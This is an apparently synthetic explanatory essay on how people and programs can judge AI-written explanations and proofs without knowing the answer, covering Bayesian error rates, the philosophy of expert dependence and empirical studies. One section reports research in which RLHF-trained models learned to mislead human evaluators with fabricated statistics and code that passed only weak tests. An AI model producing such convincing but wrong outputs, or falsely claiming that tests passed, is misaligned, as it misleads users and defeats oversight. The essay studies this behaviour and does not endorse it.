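# Judging AI-Generated Explanations and Proofs Without Knowing the Answer

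## What it means to judge an explanation without knowing the answer

AI systems usually give reasons with their answers, such as a worked solution, a summary of steps, or sometimes a complete mathematical proof. Judging such an explanation means using those reasons, and any other available evidence, to decide whether to accept the answer. Someone who already knows the right answer can compare the two, but often the person or program judging the explanation doesn't know it. This is true of students, mathematicians reading a machine-written proof, and AI models grading the work of other AI models. Philosophers studied a similar problem, laypeople's dependence on experts, well before language models existed.

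Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put ordinary readers in exactly this position. They recruited high-school graduates and showed them problems from JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. One problem asks for the value of

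$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

and gives four options. R1 chose $\pi^2/4-2$. Some participants also saw an explanation, which pairs each $x$ with $-x$. The two fractions $1/(1+e^x)$ and $1/(1+e^{-x})$ add up to 1, and $x^2\cos x$ has the same value at both points, so the exponential drops out and leaves $\int_0^{\pi/2}x^2\cos x\,dx$. Two rounds of integration by parts then give $\pi^2/4-2$. The participant had to say whether the AI's answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for judging rightly. A reader with school mathematics can follow the vocabulary and perhaps check a line or two. Whether the 2 at the end should carry a minus or a plus is harder to see, and a slip there produces $\pi^2/4+2$, which is also among the options.

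The *claim* is the statement whose truth is in question, here that the integral equals $\pi^2/4-2$. An *explanation* is any text that serves as a reason to believe a claim, from a one-line rationale to a long argument. A *proof* is an explanation meant to establish its claim with certainty, with each step following from earlier ones. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of the explanation. The experimenters had it, but the participants did not. The *evaluator* is the person or program that must accept or reject the claim.

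A statement can be definitely true or false even when the evaluator doesn't know which. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies users faced with arguments they could not have produced themselves. In its model, every statement has a fixed truth value that neither the AI nor the human can look up.

### Correct, sound, convincing, faithful

An explanation can be good in at least four senses. Its answer may be *correct*. Its argument may be *sound*, meaning that its premises are true and its steps support the claim. It may be *convincing*, meaning only that evaluators accept the claim after reading it. And it may be *faithful*, meaning that it accurately describes how the AI system reached its answer.

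A flawed argument can reach a correct answer. Suppose a solution to the integral replaces the factor $1/(1+e^x)$ with one half because that is its average over the interval. This gives the correct value, $\pi^2/4-2$, but the reasoning is invalid. If $x^2\cos x$ is replaced with $x$, the same step gives zero, whereas the true integral is negative. The step works only for functions that take the same value at $x$ and $-x$, a condition the solution never mentioned. Language models do produce arguments of this kind. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents solutions to olympiad problems that had correct final answers but in which human checkers found flawed or incomplete reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the name "Miracle Steps" for incoherent derivations that still arrive at the right result, in some cases probably because the model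 had memorised it.

A reader can also have good grounds for believing the claim without learning anything about the explanation. Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ the integrand never exceeds $x^2$, so the integral must be less than $\pi^3/12$, or about 2.6. The other three options are all above 4, so if one of the four is right, it has to be R1's. A reader who thinks of this estimate can accept the answer without reading any of the derivation.

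A sound proof guarantees a correct answer, but other explanations give weaker support. For example, the argument "this drug helped 95 of the last 100 patients, so it will help the next one" may have a true premise and a reasonable step and still reach a false conclusion.

How convincing an explanation is depends on the reader as well as the text. The worked solution with the sign error in the second integration by parts reads as smoothly as the correct version, so a reader who skims that line has no reason to object. But a correct three-line proof in unfamiliar notation may convince nobody outside its field. How often people mistake a convincing argument for a sound one is an empirical question.

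Faithfulness is the property readers most easily assume. The worked solution that accompanied R1's answer came from a different model, DeepSeek V3, which received the question and the answer and had to explain why the answer was correct. The solution's argument is sound, but it cannot be an account of how R1 reached the answer. Conversely, a model that outputs "this matches a problem in the training data, whose answer was A" might be describing its own process accurately while giving the reader no mathematics.

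Zhang and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can do without faithfulness. What they call verifiability without transparency means checking the content of an argument, or the consequences of its claim, with no access to the model's internals. For a proof this seems right, since a valid derivation is valid whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. It is less clearly right when the explanation reports on the system's own work. "All the tests passed" and "a long search turned up no counterexample" have the system's conduct as a premise. If the system never ran the tests, the explanation is unfaithful and, for that very reason, unsound. (How much an unsuccessful search is worth, supposing it really took place, is a separate question.)

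### The two errors, and what an acceptance is worth

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* is accepting a false claim or an unsound argument, and *false rejection* is rejecting a true claim or a sound argument. Whether a verdict is an error can depend on whether it is about the claim or the argument. For example, someone who approves the "replace it by one half" solution is right about the value of the integral but has falsely accepted the argument. That error would matter to an exam marker who gives credit for method, but it might not matter to an engineer who needs the number.

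An evaluator could avoid accepting any false claim by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting any true claim by accepting everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore set two targets for a review: it should accept a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, and accept a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least $1-\gamma$. These targets conflict because each additional check that might expose a false claim is also another chance for someone's mistake to make a true one fail.

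Bayes' rule connects these error rates to what the evaluator wants to know, namely how likely a claim is to be true once an evaluator has accepted it. The rule is simplest in odds. If a claim has a 75% chance of being true, the odds are 3 to 1. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{accepted})}}_{\text{posterior odds}}=\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}}_{\text{prior odds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{false})}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

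The *likelihood ratio* is how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here the observation is the acceptance. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 200 questions, 100 correctly and 100 incorrectly, so the prior odds that an answer is correct are 1 to 1. An evaluator reads every explanation and accepts 90 of the correct answers and 80 of the incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, so the posterior odds for an accepted answer are 1.125 to 1. Of the 170 accepted answers, 90 are correct, or 53%. This is only three percentage points above the 50% rate for all answers, even though the evaluator accepts 90% of the correct ones.

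The same evaluator's rejections are more informative than its approvals. It rejected 10 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so a rejected answer has only a one-in-three chance of being right. This is usually true of lenient readers. They approve so often that their approval is weak evidence, but their rare objections deserve attention.

A stricter evaluator might accept 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 12, and 92% of the answers it accepts are right, but it rejects 40 right answers. The 92% also depends on the prior. If the questions are so hard that the AI system gets only one in ten right, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 12 to 9, and an accepted answer is right 57% of the time, compared with 11% for the lenient evaluator.

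The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. It differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust". In the first example, the evaluator accepted 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 170 answers in total, so the false acceptance rate is 80% and false trust is 47% (80 out of 170). False trust changes when the AI system becomes more or less accurate, even if the evaluator's skill stays the same, so a low figure may reflect a good system and a careless evaluator.

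### Hardwig and Goldman on novices and experts

The philosophical literature starts with human experts. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers a layperson who believes something on an expert's word. The layperson has not done the relevant inquiry and may never be able to. They cannot weigh the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that the belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, he argues, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

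Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. A layperson may still reasonably decline to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Deference also requires that the chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence. With an AI system, it can be unclear whether this condition holds. If the model recalled a memorised answer and the derivation played no part in producing it, any evidence for the answer lies in whatever the training text was based on, not in the explanation.

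Hardwig leaves open how a layperson should choose when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up that case and lists five sources of evidence a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by further experts, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
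- the experts' past track records

Most of these are ways of assessing the speaker rather than the issue. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes this as the general strategy of Goldman and his successors, who think a novice has very little chance of settling the issue directly. The paper disputes that this strategy reliably leads to better justified judgments. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applies the five sources, among others, to AI systems, where they fare very differently.

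Arguments lose the most value as evidence when a language model makes them. Goldman separates direct justification, where the novice comes to see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, from indirect justification, where the novice infers expertise from performance. For example, if one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no reply, the first probably knows more. DuVall points out that this inference fails for a language model, which has a fluent reply to any objection whether or not its claim is right. In the odds formula, the reply is about as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Direct justification still works, but only for the parts of an argument that the evaluator can check.

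DuVall is more generous about agreement, on the ground that a model trained on a field's literature will usually output the field's consensus. Goldman's own analysis gives reason to be less generous. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two sources each endorsing a claim $H$. The second endorsement adds something only if

$$P(Y\mid X, H) > P(Y\mid X, \text{not-}H)$$

that is, only if the second source is more likely to go along with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman calls a source that fails this test a non-discriminating reflector. It need not copy everything: a source that follows the first 40% of the time, regardless of the truth, still adds nothing. A model that repeats the consensus adds nothing to the consensus, and on a new problem there may be no consensus to repeat. Two models with much the same training data may also share their mistakes, so their agreement counts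 for less than that of two people who worked separately.

Expert appraisal also applies to models, but in a reduced form. DuVall notes that a model has no doctorate to certify its training, so an expert can approve it only by checking its outputs, which makes the appraisal a kind of second-hand track record. Evidence of bias applies too, though mainly as a reason for caution. DuVall holds that every language model has biases from its human-written training text, and that a developer's interests can also shape the outputs. Goldman's novice used evidence of bias to choose between experts, but a bias that all the available models share gives no reason to prefer one of them. Goldman had also warned that novices find a whole field's bias much harder to detect than one expert's financial interest.

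The remaining source of evidence is the track record, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best and which applies to AI almost unchanged. A question that only experts can answer today may be one that anybody can answer later. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. A novice who watches such predictions come true has grounds for trusting the predictor without having learned any astronomy. AI systems suit this method well, since a tester can put thousands of questions with known answers to a model. The method also does not require deciding whether a machine can be an expert, which *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies however accurate the machine's predictions are. It is weakest where it matters most, because the record comes from questions that somebody could check, and the evaluator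 wants to apply it to a question that nobody at hand can. The record also supplies only the prior odds and does not show whether this particular answer is one of the system's failures.

Some philosophers argue that if a system reliably outperforms its user, the user should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict, because mixing the two can only lower accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this track-record argument, partly because AI systems lack the signs by which people notice that a human expert is in trouble, such as hesitation and self-doubt. That reason needs some qualification, because the intermediate text that some models display can contain words of doubt. But an evaluator cannot assume that those words mark the places where the model is likely to be wrong. R1's working on the integral contains the line "But wait: Is that property always valid?",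 although the property was valid and the answer was right.

Lange recommends that the user treat the output as one reason among others, and withhold or revisit deference when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. If R1 had answered $\pi^2/4+2$, the size estimate for the integral would have been a reason of this last kind. The estimate takes two lines of school mathematics, and it would have justified overruling a system with a far better record than the reader's.

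## How well people tell sound explanations from convincing ones

The exam-problem study by Palod and colleagues shows how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones, because it counts acceptances of each separately. Each participant judged eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. The five groups had about 25 people each and differed in what they saw alongside R1's answer:

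- nothing else (the answer-only group)
- R1's intermediate text, or *reasoning trace*
- a short summary of that trace, written by another model
- a *one-sided explanation*, DeepSeek V3's case for the answer
- a *two-sided explanation*, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and then reasons why it might be incorrect

The bracketed ranges in the table below are approximate 95% intervals for the likelihood ratios. They are probably somewhat too narrow, because they treat each person's judgments as independent of each other.

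| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 (1.04–1.56) | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 (1.12–1.72) | 41.9% | 60.5% |
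| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 (1.12–1.86) | 40.9% | 60.4% |

These likelihood ratios are all fairly close to 1. Even in the two-sided group, an acceptance raised the chance that the answer was right only from 50% to 59%. If the same people judged answers in the same way from a system that is right 90% of the time, their acceptance would raise the chance only to 93%, and the answers they rejected would still be right about 85% of the time. They would do better to accept every answer, unless accepting a wrong one did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

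### Do the explanations inform or only persuade?

The data from Palod and colleagues give weak support to their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, the group shown only the answer did worst, at 47.3%, and the figure was lower with all four kinds of explanation. Yet they report that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. They attribute the high baseline to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave participants some basis for judging.

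The two-sided and summary groups both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the paper describes the two-sided group as the only one that did. The trace group accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than the answer-only group and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones, and it matched the two-sided group in accuracy. Together, the four groups that saw some explanation accepted 71% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% in the answer-only group. The extra acceptances were therefore almost entirely of right answers, whereas pure persuasion would have increased acceptance of wrong answers too.

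The trace group accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than the two-sided group, so it made more false acceptances and fewer false rejections. Someone who mainly fears acting on a wrong answer might therefore prefer the two-sided format.

Chance could account for most of these differences. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so its standard error is about five points, and the standard error of a gap between two groups is about seven. One-sided readers accepted 58.0% of wrong answers and two-sided readers 46.9%. In a simple comparison of those rates, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight if the formats made no difference (p ≈ 0.12). The two-sided group was 7.3 points more accurate than the answer-only group, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

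In an appendix, Palod and colleagues report stronger results from a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some people being better judges and some questions being harder. It gives p = 0.017 for the gap in false acceptance between one-sided and two-sided explanations, and p = 0.032 for the accuracy gap between two-sided explanations and the answer alone. These results call for caution for two reasons. First, they come from a set of twelve comparisons with no correction for their number, so one or two results below 0.05 would not be very surprising even if the explanations made no difference. Second, the model produces narrower intervals than the plain comparison, though allowing for differences between people normally widens them when each person sees only one format. Palod and colleagues don't explain the extra precision. The model shows no difference in accuracy between the trace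 and the two-sided explanation (p = 0.93) and no clear difference in false acceptance (p = 0.14).

It seems fair to say that explanations of any kind helped these readers a little, and that two-sided explanations deserve a larger trial.

The two-sided explanation of the integral from the previous section shows how the format might work. R1's answer, $\pi^2/4-2$, was right, but V3 had to argue against it anyway. One of its objections was that if $\int_0^{\pi/2}x\sin x\,dx$ came out as −1 instead of 1, the result would be $\pi^2/4+2$, so a reader would know exactly which line to check. The other objections were mostly generic, for example that the symmetry property "might be misapplied". V3 produced objections to right and wrong answers alike, so readers can't judge an answer by whether V3 objected to it, and an objection helps them only if they can check it.

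Two-sided explanations might also do harm. On problems that participants said they could not solve, the two-sided group judged 56.7% of answers correctly and the answer-only group 46.7%. On problems where participants said they knew the answer immediately, the two-sided group judged 61.5% correctly and the answer-only group 80.0%. Few judgments fell into this second category, so the reversal may be noise. It would also fit if invented objections led some people to abandon a correct judgment.

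### Feeling that one understands

After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But V3 wrote the one-sided explanations, which contained no information about how R1 had reached its answers, so participants were apparently rating how well they could follow the text.

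Readers' sense that the trace had helped them understand was closely tied to accepting the answer, but it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged 55.8% of answers correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The experiment cannot show whether finding the trace helpful led readers to accept the answer, since someone who already believes an answer may be more inclined to call the reasoning helpful.

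In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants looked at charts with highlighted regions that supposedly showed what a simulated AI had used to classify the data, and then predicted the AI's classifications. The researchers controlled how closely the highlighting matched the region the AI really used. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their success at predicting the AI only when the highlighting was fully accurate. Readers who can't check an explanation therefore can't tell whether their rating of it reflects how well they can predict the AI.

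### Arguments written for a fixed conclusion

V3 had to defend R1's answer even when that answer was wrong, which weakens the one-sided explanations however well they are written.

In the 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*, the blogger and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, with signs that give imperfect clues about which one. An honest inquirer weighs all the signs before writing down a conclusion. A hired arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of the page, then fills the space above it with signs that favour box B. Because the arguer had already chosen the conclusion, the signs listed above it don't change how likely it is to be true. If the arguer picked box B because its owner paid more, the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

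Selective reporting is hard to judge for a reader who cannot examine the subject directly, because each true fact reported is real evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) considers an arguer who may state only truths but may leave things out. If the reader takes each statement at face value, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can lead them to any conclusion. The reader therefore has to consider how the arguer chose what to report.

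*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a follow-up to Yudkowsky's essay, illustrates the effect with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head is twice as probable if the coin is biased towards heads, so at face value the three heads give a likelihood ratio of $2^3=8$ in favour of that bias.

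Now suppose that the reporter wanted to suggest a heads bias all along, and would have named three heads, picked at random, whenever there were at least three to name. Then the report shows only that the ten flips included at least three heads, and the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{at least 3 heads}\mid \text{heads-biased})}{P(\text{at least 3 heads}\mid \text{tails-biased})}=\frac{0.997}{0.701}\approx 1.42$$

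If the reporter instead names every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. The likelihood ratio is then $2^3/2^7=1/16$, which is fairly strong evidence for the tails-biased coin. The same three true statements can therefore be strong evidence for a heads bias, weak evidence for it, or evidence against it, depending on the reporter's rule.

For an explanation, the corresponding ratio is

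$$\frac{P(\text{the model produces a case this good}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{the model produces a case this good}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

The strength of an explanation as evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing an explanation this good if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing one if it is false. The ratio depends on how hard it is to make a false claim convincing to a particular reader. A complete proof that the reader can check line by line has a very high ratio, even if its author was paid to write it, because a false claim has no valid proof. Two hundred fluent words about a calculus problem have a ratio close to 1 for a reader who can check only a few of them. The ratio can also fall below 1. If a skilled and motivated advocate offers only a feeble argument, that is probably evidence against the claim.

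A conclusion fixed in advance is not a reason to ignore an argument altogether. It only means that readers shouldn't count the fact that someone argued for the claim as evidence for it. *The Bottom Line* was mainly about the evidence people should draw from their own conclusions, its author explains in the comments, and was never meant as an all-purpose way to dismiss other people's arguments.

A two-sided explanation partly undoes the filtering because the reader can compare the best case the model produced for each side. Debate between two AI systems extends this idea.

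### Training on human approval

A hired arguer has to guess what will persuade the reader, but training can remove much of that guesswork for a model. Most chat models go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the original model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. This favours right answers to the extent that raters can recognise them. But when the model cannot find the right answer, it can raise its score only by giving a more convincing wrong one.

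*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's outputs. The study used two small models, weak by today's standards, and two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

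The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated human judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two responses. For programming, they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

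After training, evaluators approved more outputs in all three set-ups, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The false acceptance rates rose sharply:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

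Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. A lack of effort by the evaluators cannot explain it either. In the reading task, they used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and in the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

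Training made errors in the outputs harder for evaluators to catch with their usual checks. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending option A and end by defending option B, which is easy to spot. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of economic statistics the model had made up. In programming, the trained model's code was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was clear enough that the error was easy to find.

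The cause of these changes is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found serious problems in the reading task. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages average about 5,000. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, it classed 86 to 88% of the examples as lacking the information needed to answer the question, so the model being trained usually had no way of knowing the right answer. The reward model saw only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

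Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When the newer model was used with stories cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming training. The code had also cut about a third of the programming problems, so the programming result is in doubt too, though less so than the reading results.

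A second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that popular training software often truncates text, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters do not have time to check long documents.

The reply is partly right, because a reward model that cannot check whether an answer is correct is a reasonable stand-in for a rater who cannot tell. But Wen and colleagues had presented their training as standard practice, and a developer would not normally train a model to answer questions about stories it has mostly not seen. The outputs still fooled human evaluators who were trying hard, and these results give an idea of what training can produce when it rewards only plausibility. They are poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training, which depends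 on how often raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When raters can, a correct answer is often the easiest way to win their approval. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### When the evidence is within reach

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates to compare answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini models to ten questions about digital circuits. No model matched the official solution to any of the first seven, yet in 68% of their judgments on those questions, the students labelled a wrong response as correct. The first question was about the order in which an unusually wired circuit counts. The official answer begins 0, 6, 2, 5, but GPT and Claude both treated the circuit as an ordinary counter that runs from 0 to 7. A student could have caught this error by working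 out a single step from the diagram, because the circuit goes from 0 to 6, not 0 to 1. The confident explanations may have made that step seem unnecessary.

The 68% figure probably overstates how easily the students were fooled. They knew which company's model had written each response, and they chose which two models to compare. They also had to say which model had produced the correct answer, and although "none of them" was an option, that wording invites people to pick a model. For the sixth and seventh questions, the models designed circuits that did the required job but broke a constraint in the problem, so a student who accepted them was wrong only by the strict standard of the official solution. Every response to the first seven questions was wrong, so the figure is a false acceptance rate with no matching rate for right answers. Students who accepted everything and students with some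 ability to tell right answers from wrong ones could both have produced it.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in a fact-checking task. Its 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, the system's stated certainty and two source documents they could open on the same screen. They used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, better than that of any group in the exam-problem study.

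The two figures are not strictly comparable. Participants who did not use the verdict chose to "do more research", a milder response than calling it wrong, and a short document about windmills is easier to check than an integral. Still, participants reported relying on the documents more than on any other source of information, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier work that Warren and colleagues cite, where people had to click links to see the sources, they opened one or more only 22 to 28% of the time.

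The kind of explanation mattered much less. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty score restated. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they relied on right or wrong verdicts. But people given an explanation looked at less of the evidence. In those two groups, 55% and 57% opened every document, compared with 83% in the third. This did no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations summarised documents that readers could open if something looked odd, but it could matter more where checking takes more work.

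An older fact-checking study by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) is titled after its main finding, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. The researchers also tried explanations that argued both sides, and Palod and colleagues modelled their two-sided format on a similar one.

### Experts and the loss of a signal

The evaluators in these experiments were school-leavers, students, crowdworkers and freelancers. Specialists can check more of an argument in their own field, but they also rely on shortcuts, some of which no longer work. The mathematician Terence Tao described one in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*. People who were bad at mathematics also used to write it badly and stress the wrong things, so readers could often tell from the prose that something was wrong. "But AI has broken that signal," Tao said. AI-generated arguments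 look convincing whether they are right or wrong, and he warned that mathematicians might accept some because they look rigorous.

If Tao is right, competent writing has lost its value as evidence. DuVall makes a similar argument about fluent replies to objections. Tao's remark is a practitioner's observation, so it does not show how often specialists accept flawed machine-written proofs. Competent writing was never enough to establish that a difficult proof was correct. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in Cambridge in 1993, the audience applauded. A reviewer checking the written proof later found a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to repair.

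## Why proving a claim and refuting it are different tasks

According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. A single solution would have refuted it. For more than 350 years mathematicians found none, but that did not prove the theorem, because a claim about infinitely many cases needs an argument that covers them all.

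Every claim about *all* cases is lopsided in this way, and a claim about *some* case is lopsided in the opposite direction. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39, but for $n=40$ it gives 1,681, which is $41\times 41$. That one value refutes the claim that the formula always gives a prime and proves the claim that it sometimes doesn't, because denying an "all" claim means asserting a "some" claim.

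Naming one pair of positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ with $a^2=2b^2$ would prove the claim that such a pair exists, but refuting it means ruling out every pair. A short argument does this. In their prime factorizations, $a^2$ has an even number of 2s and $2b^2$ has an odd number, so they are never equal. A claim about infinitely many cases can have a short proof if the cases share a structure that the argument can use.

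| Form of the claim | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Every X has the property | an argument that covers every X | one X without the property |
| Some X has the property | one X with the property | an argument that covers every X |
| For every X there is a suitable Y | an argument that covers every X | one X, plus an argument that no Y suits it |

Claims of mixed form, like the one in the last row, can be hard both to prove and to refute. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026. Refuting a conjecture about growth takes ever larger arrangements of points and a proof that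 the number of such pairs in them grows too fast, so no single arrangement would have been enough.

### A broken proof leaves the claim undecided

The reviewer who found the gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem refuted the argument, but the theorem was still true. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *Proofs and Refutations*, distinguished *global* counterexamples, which refute a conjecture, from *local* ones, which refute only a step in its proof. The exam-integral solution that replaced $1/(1+e^x)$ with one half reached the correct answer, but the function $x$ is a local counterexample to that step.

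A reader who finds a fatal gap should therefore return to roughly what they believed before they read the proof. Suppose a mathematician gives a conjecture a 50% chance, reads a proof, moves to 95%, and then discovers that a central step fails. The sensible estimate is about 50% again, not 5%. (It may be somewhat lower if a capable author's failure is itself evidence, which is a separate question.)

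The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, shows the difference. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Within hours a second manuscript appeared, by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Several people then used AI to find potential problems in Masullo's argument, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that Masullo himself regards the 940-page manuscript as far from ready. Proof-checking software has verified Alpöge and Claude's proof, which shows that the hypothesis is true, though a reader who knew only of the objections to Masullo's manuscript might have come to doubt it.

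Gwern observes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that a flawed proof of a true claim seems much more common than a false claim. OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on 372 open problems fits that observation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs and withdrawn three within days. In each repaired case, one argument failed but the claim survived, and withdrawing a proof doesn't refute its claim. But the pattern probably depends on how authors choose what to prove. Mathematicians mostly try to prove conjectures that examples and analogies already support. A model answering an exam question often reaches its answer through the derivation alone, so an error in the derivation is more likely to mean that the answer is wrong.

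Refuting a claim shows that every argument for it is flawed. For example, $n^2+n+41$ equals $41\times41$ when $n=40$. Anyone who knows this can reject a ten-page proof that the formula always gives a prime, without reading the proof or knowing where the error is.

### Claims with short certificates

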